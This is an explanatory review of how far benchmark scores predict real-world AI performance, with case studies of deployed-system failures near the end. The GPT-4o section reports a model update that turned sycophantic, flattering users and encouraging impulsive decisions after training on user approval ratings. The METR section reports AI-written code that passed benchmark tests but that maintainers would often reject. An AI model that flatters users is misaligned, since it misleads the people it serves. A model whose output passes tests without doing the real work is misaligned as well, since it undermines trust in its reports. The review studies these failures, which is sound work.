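The drop from 97% to 86% seems to reflect frequent failures in a minority of question families rather than general unreliability. On the other families, the top models are, if anything, more consistent than their single-try scores suggest. This pattern fits a failure mode better than random slips, which makes the failures more useful to know about, because a developer can look for what the affected families have in common.

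Vision errors caused 73% of all wrong answers. According to Rojas, misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture accounted for 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounting objects for another 23%. Kelly and colleagues, who built the exam, found that longer reasoning helped models much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

The 73% partly reflects what the exam contains, because 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include a picture. Those prompts would account for more than half of the errors even if they were no harder than the rest. On average, a prompt with a picture led to about twice as many wrong answers as one without. The breakdown may differ for the best models, since weaker ones presumably made most of the mistakes.

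### Choosing prompts because models fail them

To build the exam, Kelly and colleagues first drew up a list of abilities from social-media posts in which people showed new models making elementary mistakes. They then wrote new seed questions and tried each one four times on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once, so the exam's prompts are not a random sample of easy questions. A question also had to be simple and relatable, and a failure on it had to look absurd.

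This kind of selection can greatly raise the measured error rate. Suppose there are 1,000 easy questions. Models get 50 of them wrong 30% of the time and the other 950 wrong 0.1% of the time, so the overall error rate is 1.6%. Each question gets 20 tries, four on each of five models, and stays in the test if any try fails. All 50 harder questions will almost certainly stay, along with about 19 of the others. The same models will have an error rate of about 22% on the selected questions.

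Because of this selection, the exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, and the general rate cannot be recovered from its results. An 85.8% score therefore does not mean that leading models are unreliable on one in seven of the things people find easy. The selection probably also widens the Family Reliability Gap, because the filter tends to remove questions that every model always gets right.

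The filter was fairly loose, though. A question that all five models answer correctly 97% of the time would still produce at least one error in 20 independent tries about 46% of the time, so the exam can include questions that models rarely miss. Humanity's Last Exam had a much stricter rule, which rejected questions that existing models could answer. The panel for Humanity's First Exam did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, so nobody chose the questions to match that model's particular mistakes. Three of the four prompts in each family are variations on a seed, so a model can do badly on a family only if it also fails on the variations or repeatedly fails on the seed itself.

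Selection also favored people. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had correctly answered each seed in the final set. Even so, the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, compared with 96 to 98% for the leading models. The two figures may not cover the same prompts, but they make it doubtful that people would get all 16 answers in a family right much more often than the best models do. DeepMind does not seem to have tested this. People may err for different reasons than models do, such as boredom, and might correct more of their mistakes if asked to check.

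The exam is good evidence that models with near-perfect scores on single tries can have persistent weaknesses, but poor evidence of how common those weaknesses are, because its questions were selected by looking for failures. DeepMind's public contest, which runs until December 15, has the same limitation because it asks people to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong.

### Does consistency come with mastery?

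In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) used questions that had not been chosen to confuse models. They took 100 examples from each of six existing benchmarks, ranging from the sentiment of film reviews to graduate-level science. They tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 24 forms of every example.

The forms combined two wordings of the instructions, two or four sample questions, two settings for the randomness of the answers, and three levels of noise. In the noisy forms, the team replaced the spaces with another character, such as a tab, or put random characters before and after the prompt. They counted a model as consistent on an example only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

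Consistency rose with accuracy, which explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency across the 54 combinations of model and benchmark. On the film reviews, every model scored between 95% and 97% and was consistent on 81 to 94% of the reviews. If errors had been independent, the models would have been consistent on only 33 to 54%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness mostly follows once a model has mastered a task. They suggest that researchers can put less effort into measuring robustness separately, and that models are already reliable enough to use on older tasks.

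This is the strongest evidence so far against the worry about saturated benchmarks, because it concerns the tests that researchers have abandoned as solved. It also agrees with Humanity's First Exam more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In both, models with about 97% accuracy gave a clean set of answers on roughly 80 to 95% of items, well above the share expected if errors were independent. One team compares that figure with chance and finds it high, while the other compares it with 100% and finds it low. The right comparison depends on the use. Someone sorting film reviews can tolerate unstable verdicts on one in ten, but someone automating payments probably cannot.

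Nobody filtered the film reviews for failures, yet the models still gave at least one different answer on 6 to 19% of them. Deliberate selection therefore cannot fully explain inconsistency on easy tasks, although some of those reviews may be mixed, so that neither verdict is clearly wrong.

Several results in the paper are reasons to keep measuring consistency separately from accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were both about 94% accurate, within a point of each other. But the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%, a gap too wide to be chance with 100 questions. A developer comparing only their accuracy would have missed this difference. Accuracy predicts consistency well across benchmarks that range from easy to hard, but much less well between two models near the top of the same benchmark,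 where saturation makes models hard to tell apart.

An average score can also hide changes in individual answers. In the same experiments, changing the form of the prompt barely affected average accuracy, because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

A model can also be consistently wrong. The paper draws on ToRR, a benchmark about reading tables, in which a model is robust if its score on each question varies little. On ToRR's financial questions, the small model Llama 3.1 8B was the most robust of 14 models, but its accuracy was 4%.

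The conclusion also covers only mild changes to the form of a prompt. It does not extend to swapping the subject and object of a sentence, as HANS does, because that changes the meaning and the right answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge other gaps, including deliberate attacks, closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and tasks in which a model uses tools.

Some newer evidence on tool use comes from ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday chores such as reconciling expenses and booking venues. Faisal (2026) reports in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* that the best of 12 models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of its attempts. 林 (2026) reports in *頂尖AI代理處理日常瑣事力不從心 測試顯示失敗率破三成* that when researchers ran each chore three times under identical conditions, Astra succeeded all three times on less than half of the chores. That figure would be about 24% if its errors were independent,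 and 62.5% if it always solved or always failed a given chore. The benchmark is far from saturated, so the result is compatible with the view that models become consistent on tasks as they master them. It also means that a user who has seen an agent do a chore correctly once cannot yet count on it to do so again.

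## Whether success on one dataset carries over to other tasks

Altered and repeated questions still test the original task, so they don't show whether a model will do well on a different one. For example, the best model on ImageNet may not be the best at sorting photographs of diseased leaves. Researchers study this by scoring many models on a well-known dataset and on several others, then correlating the scores or the rankings.

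The correlation *r* between models' scores on two datasets ranges from −1 to 1. If the scores on both datasets follow bell curves, the chance that two randomly chosen models rank in the same order on both is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

| Correlation | Pairs in the same order on both datasets |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0 | 50% |

If model scores on a dataset and on another task have a correlation of 0.5, a reader who uses the dataset to choose between two models will pick the worse one for that task a third of the time.

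The studies also differ in what they carry over to the new dataset:

- Some test a finished model on new data with the same categories, without further training.
- Some take a model trained on ImageNet and train it further on the new task, which is called fine-tuning.
- Some carry over only the architecture, meaning the design of the network, and train it from scratch on the new data.

### Studies that found carry-over

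Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8% on twelve other datasets, including pictures of food, birds, cars, aircraft and textures. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with average accuracy on the twelve when they fine-tuned the networks, and 0.99 when they left each network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output.

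The 0.99 correlation depended on retraining every network on ImageNet with the same settings. When Kornblith and colleagues used other researchers' published versions, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four training choices, such as label smoothing, which discourages a network from being too sure of its answers. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but they lowered accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Fine-tuning removed most of this effect.

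Success on ImageNet carried over less well when only the architecture was reused, without the pretrained weights. When Kornblith and colleagues trained the networks from scratch on other datasets, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new dataset was 0.86 for the five larger datasets but only 0.29 for the seven with fewer than 10,000 training images.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked at finished models. They trained more than 3,000, from old methods such as nearest neighbors to modern networks, and tested each on data like its training data and on a shifted version of the same task. The accuracies fell almost on a straight line, not only for rebuilt test sets such as ImageNetV2 but also for some larger shifts. For 162 models that classify satellite images, accuracy on the original regions and years explained 98% of the variation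 in accuracy on later images from the worst-scoring region. (Both accuracies were on the probit scale.)

Their explanation starts from a simplified world in which pictures are points in a space with *d* dimensions and the two categories form round clouds. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and pushes them in some random direction. When *d* is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction a classifier relies on, so the push hardly matters. What remains affects every linear classifier by the same rule:

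probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, one classifier's accuracy falls from 97.7% to 91.9%, and another's falls from 84.1% to 75.8%. Their ranking stays the same regardless of how far the scores fall.

Accuracy on familiar data stops reliably predicting accuracy on new data when the shift between them affects some classifiers more than others. In a test on breast-cancer tissue, models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can make the correlation between the two accuracies negative, so that models with better scores on familiar data do worse on new data.

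In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether researchers would have picked the same architectures if they had spent the 2010s on a different dataset. Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset with ImageNet's dimensions (1,000 categories of 1,000 images each) but none of its categories, and used software to label the images from their web captions. They then trained nine well-known architectures on it from scratch, with the same small tuning budget for each.

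The nine networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. When each network's accuracy was divided by that of the oldest network, AlexNet, the results on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99. Accuracies were much lower on the other dataset, at about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet.

This match is impressive, since two unrelated rankings of nine architectures would agree by chance once in 362,880 tries. But the architectures are milestones from a decade of research, chosen partly because software libraries still offer them. Most are far apart in accuracy, and an architecture that worked only on ImageNet would probably not have stayed popular enough to be included.

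### Studies that found little or none

In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) randomly sampled 500 architectures that needed about the same amount of computation. They trained each one from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets, then compared how the architectures ranked on each dataset.

| Dataset | Categories | Rank correlation with ImageNet | With an ImageNet subset that has a similar number of categories |
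|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

The average correlation with ImageNet was 0.19. For power lines and natural scenes, picking an architecture by its ImageNet score would have worked worse than picking one at random. The last column shows that much of the difference between datasets came from the number of categories. Networks with many layers did well on ImageNet's 1,000 categories but tended to do worse when the team cut ImageNet down to five or two categories.

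The zero for concrete has a simpler cause. Nearly every network classified almost every picture correctly, so there was no real ranking to compare.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, fine-tuned 19 ImageNet models on six datasets that people had collected for a practical purpose. Models with very low ImageNet scores did worse on these too. Among models above 70% on ImageNet, however, the relationship almost disappeared:

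| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Expected gain for 10 more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 1.1 points |
| Eye disease in retinal scans | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Proteins under a microscope | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

The satellite task was saturated, with most models above 99%. The retinal task was not. Changing the colors and angles of the training images more strongly raised the score there by 3 points on a 100-point scale, far more than a newer architecture did. (A large CLIP model did better than the other models on four of the six tasks, so some kinds of progress did carry over.)

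ImageNet accuracy also only partly predicts performance on ecology tasks. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 models on nine tasks, such as identifying plants, fungi and individual beluga whales. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the overall result was 0.55, and it was 0.42 among models above 75% on ImageNet. BioCLIP 2, a model trained on pictures of living things, scored 80.0% on ImageNet and DINOv2 scored 86.7%, but both averaged 41.7 on the ecology tasks.

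Stevens concludes that ImageNet ranks two models in the wrong order about 22% of the time overall and 30% of the time among models above the 75% line. Those figures come from the formula ½(1 − correlation), which is exact for Kendall's tau but not for the Spearman correlation used here. If the scores are normally distributed, the correct figures would be about 31% and 36%. The drop in correlation between the two groups is less certain than either figure, because the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.42 above the line runs from 0.15 to 0.65.

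### Why the results differ

Several of these teams used CIFAR-10, so their results on it can help explain why their findings differ. Kornblith and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and Salaudeen and Hardt all found that models or architectures that did better on ImageNet also did better on CIFAR-10, while Tuggener and colleagues found a slightly negative relationship. Salaudeen and Hardt trained from scratch, as Tuggener and colleagues did, so the main difference is probably which networks they compared. Salaudeen and Hardt's nine milestone networks differ enormously in size and design. Tuggener's 500 networks all had the same computing budget and differed only in the number, width and arrangement of their layers, and the best arrangement depends on the dataset. Tuggener and colleagues also trained their networks only briefly, but training about six times longer on CIFAR-10 did not raise the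 correlation.

The choice of networks cannot explain what Fang and colleagues found, because Kornblith and colleagues got a high correlation from an even narrower range of ImageNet scores. Fang's team thinks the source of the images matters most. They found that all twelve datasets in Kornblith's study came from the web, usually through keyword searches, as ImageNet did. ImageNot also came from the web, though its categories differ from ImageNet's. If they are right, a model that improves on one set of web photographs also improves on others, but not necessarily on retinal scans or microscope slides.

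The source of the pictures is a plausible but incomplete explanation, because Insects, the dataset that agreed best with ImageNet in Tuggener's experiment, consists of specimens photographed in a museum collection. Miller's satellite and wildlife results do not contradict Fang's. They show that a model that is good at recognizing animals from familiar cameras tends to be good with unfamiliar cameras too, but they do not show that a model good at ImageNet will be good at recognizing animals.

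How researchers measure agreement also matters. Kornblith's 0.96 is a correlation with the average of twelve datasets, which evens out differences between them, whereas Fang's figures are for one dataset at a time. On melanoma, Fang's team scored models by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model rates a random malignant picture as more suspicious than a random harmless one. ImageNet accuracy predicted this score less well than it predicted plain accuracy on the same pictures.

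Small samples of models make these findings less certain. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) notes that with fifteen models, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. Fang's team had at most 18 models above 70%, so a correlation of 0.1 does not rule out a true value of 0.5. Their estimated gains are better evidence than the correlations. Even if newer models are reliably better at diagnosing cassava leaves, a ten-point gain on ImageNet comes with a gain of only 0.2 points on that task, which is too small to be of much use.

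### One factor behind many language-model scores

Researchers can test a language model on dozens of benchmarks without retraining it, then put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns, called the first component, that captures the most variation between models. If the first component captures nearly all of that variation, a single number describes each model well, and a model's score on one benchmark is a good guide to its scores on the others.

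For *K* benchmarks whose scores have similar correlations, averaging *r*, the first component's share of the variation is about

(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *K*

With ten benchmarks and an average correlation of 0.72, the first principal component explains about 75% of the variance in scores. This share is never zero, and it would be at least 25% even with four unrelated benchmarks.

Published estimates of how much variance in benchmark scores the first component explains are fairly consistent. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found nearly 80% for 77 open models, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and ten benchmarks and found 75%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer,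 2026) found 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks, and cites a study by Ilić and Gignac that found 66% for 591 models. In tests of human intelligence, the first component usually explains 40 to 60%.

Agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that models have a general ability, because other things can produce the same pattern. Old, small models do badly on most benchmarks and new, large ones do well, so two benchmarks will usually agree if the table covers several years. Krakauer points out that the models also learn from many of the same web pages. The cause may not matter for predicting one score from another, unless the next model is better for a different reason, in which case the prediction may fail.

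Some of the variation outside the first component is also systematic. In the *Cost-Efficient Estimation* data, up to three components were larger than chance would produce. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, the second component emphasized mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that after accounting for the common factor, models that did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. A forum post, *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks*, reports that tests of long, multi-step work form a separate group, which includes SWE-bench Verified, command-line tasks and, surprisingly, chess puzzles.

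The common factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer grouped models by release date and compared their scores on four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The last group has only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. The decline is suggestive, but adding a few models could reverse it.

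Even benchmarks in the same subject can rank models differently. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a Kendall's tau of 0.99 between two sets of competition mathematics problems, which means almost every pair of models was in the same order on both. But *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics word problems. The rankings became much more similar once every model had a chance to adapt to each test, so some of the disagreement came from the unequal preparation that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues described.

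### Why agreement fades among the best models

Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of a shared ability and a part specific to that benchmark, which includes sampling error. If the shared ability has a standard deviation of *a* points across the models and the specific part has one of *s* points, the correlation between two benchmarks is

*r* = *a*² ÷ (*a*² + *s*²)

Let *s* be 3 points throughout.

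| Models compared | Spread of shared ability (*a*) | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models from several years | 10 points | 0.92 | 87% |
| The leading models | 2 points | 0.31 | 60% |
| The leading models on a nearly saturated test | 1 point | 0.10 | 53% |

The benchmarks measure the shared ability equally well in the first two rows. The correlation falls only because the leading models differ little in that ability, so the parts of their scores specific to each benchmark determine the ranking. Saturation makes this worse by compressing the remaining differences near the maximum score.

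*Benchmark Meta2 Evaluation* (2024) reports that two benchmarks often agree closely across a wide range of models but poorly on the top few. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) examined answers to individual questions on five benchmarks and found that each was least informative about the models at the top of its range, which are the ones people most want to compare.

A weak correlation among the leading models is hard to establish, though, because there are so few of them. With five models, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.5. Combining benchmarks helps somewhat. In *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), scores on eight benchmarks predicted the order of closely ranked models on a ninth better than scores on four did. The paper concludes that comparing closely ranked models near the maximum score still requires tests that separate them.

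### What a result on one dataset can support

Papers that test on only one dataset or task are common in some subfields, and most of them report a small improvement over a recent method. The evidence that results carry over is weakest for such small improvements. The ImageNot result concerns differences that built up over a decade. If one architecture beats another by ten points on ImageNet, a reader can reasonably expect it to win on other large collections of web photographs, but not by the same margin or with the same accuracy.

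A gain of half a point may not carry over to other tasks, even if it is statistically significant. Label smoothing and the other training choices that Kornblith and colleagues identified slightly raised ImageNet accuracy but made the networks' features, used without fine-tuning, much less useful for other tasks. Fang and colleagues tried two ways of varying the training images that both improved a network's performance on ImageNet, but only one also helped on the camera-trap and retinal tasks. Both techniques would have looked equally convincing if tested only on ImageNet.

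The new task also has to resemble the old one in ways that affect the ranking. The ranking is less likely to hold if the new task has two categories instead of a thousand, has only a few thousand training examples, or uses microscope images. For language models, a large lead on a broad exam is fair evidence that a model will also do better on other exams. It is weaker evidence about long tasks that involve tools, and exam scores are almost no help in choosing between two leading models.

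Researchers who add a second dataset should choose one on which their method could plausibly fail. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) found a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet and two close variants of it, so testing on all three adds little to testing on one. The correlation was about 0.6 with sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult photographs. Fang's six tasks have little in common except that none of the images came from the web, but on four of them, a model's average accuracy on the other five predicted its rank better than its ImageNet accuracy did.

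## Failures recorded in deployed systems

Researchers test a model on a second dataset before anyone depends on it, while reports on deployed systems cover what happens afterward. A good case report can show that a system performed differently in practice than in testing, and often why, but not how common such gaps are. People investigate failures more readily than successes, and nobody has a complete list of deployed systems from which to calculate a failure rate.

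The cause of each gap also matters, because a disappointing product is not necessarily evidence against popular benchmarks. Narrow coverage explains some of the five well-documented cases described here, and a badly defined target or changed conditions of use explain others, but saturation did not cause any of them.

### Face analysis

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that label a face as male or female. They first examined two existing benchmarks and found that darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government set, and 7.4% of those in Adience. They then collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type.

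| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 93.7% | 90.0% | 87.9% |
| Errors on darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Errors on darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Errors on lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Errors on lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The average hides a slice here, as it did for the classifier that failed on night scenes, and the older benchmarks would have hidden it better. With IJB-A's mix of people and the same error rate within each group, Microsoft's overall error would be

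0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0.0% ≈ 2.2%

so its accuracy would rise from 93.7% to 97.8% without any improvement in the product. IJB-A also has only about 22 darker-skinned women, too few to measure their error rate with any precision.

Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality, because poor photographs from some countries could have produced the same pattern. Microsoft's service made no errors on the men or lighter-skinned women in these portraits, but it misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that facial features or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data could also contribute, so skin color itself may not be the reason.

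Narrow coverage within datasets is the likely cause, though the evidence is indirect. None of the three companies reported benchmark scores in its documentation or disclosed its training data, so the audit's results cannot be compared with official earlier scores. The audit also tested the services only as they were in spring 2017, and it used portraits rather than customers' own pictures. It is strong evidence that an average can hide a large failure in a commercial product, but weaker evidence that a particular benchmark misled the product's developers.

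### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, offered a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83; random guessing gives 0.5.

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model in 2021 on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model issued alerts for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study.

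The difference came largely from what each side counted as a correct prediction. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that measure by recognizing patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded predictions that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, considered Epic's definition of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

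This failure was not a case of saturation or narrow task coverage, because Epic's figures were well below the maximum and a larger or more varied test with the same labels would have repeated the mistake.

The case also shows the danger of generalizing from one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations of the same model with AUCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

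Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that hospitals train this version on their own records, using a standard clinical definition called Sepsis-3. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each health system to catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

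| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

These AUCs are close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reports for the new version, so this time the results support the developer's figures. Epic and the evaluators now use the same definition of sepsis, which makes agreement more likely.

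A higher AUC does not guarantee more useful alerts. The model had its highest AUC at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. Out of 1,000 visits to MetroHealth, about 18 involve sepsis, and the model catches 11. It also raises false alarms for about 4% of the other 982 visits, or 39. This means 11 of the 50 alerts, or 22%, are correct (the study's unrounded figures give 20%).

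The last row of the table is another reason for caution. The model cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis before one was available. These patients made up nearly a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the AUC there does not measure how well the model would work for them.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, had a similar gap in its test data. The system examines photographs of the retina, and its laboratory accuracy was more than 90%, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports a validation of such a system on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's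 national screening program. The validation included only "gradable" photographs, which were clear enough to diagnose.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to read. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

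The model was still accurate on the photographs it could grade. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. The model was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. It found 91.4% of true cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who reviewed the same images, and had about the same rate of false alarms.

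If a clinic's system rejects 21% of its images and judges 94.7% of the others correctly, only about 75% of all the images get a correct answer on the spot:

0.79 × 94.7% ≈ 75%

This is a rough guide because it combines figures from two studies, but it shows how a system can be as accurate as advertised and still disappoint users a quarter of the time.

The main cause was a change in conditions of use. Narrow coverage contributed, since a test that included unreadable photographs would have revealed the rejections in advance, but no set of photographs would have revealed the slow internet or the burden on patients of a second trip. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that, as a remedy, eye specialists began reviewing unreadable images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral, with no change to the model. Google later reported that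 the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide.

Deployment conditions also include the users. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports on a 2026 study that points to a communication gap between medical chatbots and their users.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit it. On Monday, the company began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

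OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed explanation of how the update passed the company's checks.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed datasets | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, especially on behavior |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model comes across in use | Some felt that its behavior was slightly off |
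| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | No warning reported |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related behavior, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet added any of this work to its release checks. The expert testers did not identify sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their vague unease against good test results and satisfied users, and released the update.

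The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The user trial was therefore less independent than it seemed. It partly measured approval through the same kind of ratings that the model had just been trained to earn, so a model that had become better at pleasing people would likely do well. Adding more users would have made the result more precise without making the trial better at detecting sycophancy.

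Afterward, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to several other changes:

- Problems with behavior, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, could now block a release, even if the evidence was a tester's judgment and the measured results looked good.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- Conversations with expert testers would count for more in the final decision.
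- The company would improve its offline tests and user trials, and describe known limitations when announcing even small updates.

Of the five cases, OpenAI's update best fits the complaint about narrow coverage. The tests covered several subjects but not whether the model agreed with bad ideas, which mattered to users. Even an easy test of this behavior might have helped, while a harder mathematics test would not have. OpenAI published no scores for the update, so outsiders cannot calculate the size of the gap or check whether any existing test showed signs of it.

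The testers' warning also looks clearer in hindsight than it was. OpenAI does not report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. If testers have such doubts about half of all updates, the doubts are a poor reason to stop a release.

### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passed the tests

Programming allows a more direct comparison between benchmark scores and practice, because a project's maintainers can judge the same code that the benchmark scored. METR made this comparison in the SWE-bench Verified study mentioned earlier.

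The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, from the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Five models wrote the AI changes, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet from September 2025. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted, and did not tell the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so a rejection did not always mean the work was bad. METR corrected for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

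The models' average score was 34.9 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, and still 24.2 points lower after the correction. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers would have accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate, which is considerable with only 47 human changes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected gap between about 15 and 29 points. There would still be a gap, but its size is less certain than METR's margin suggests.

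Some of the rejected changes did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests do not check. Two leading models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had nearly the same number of changes that passed the tests (61 and 63), but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse.

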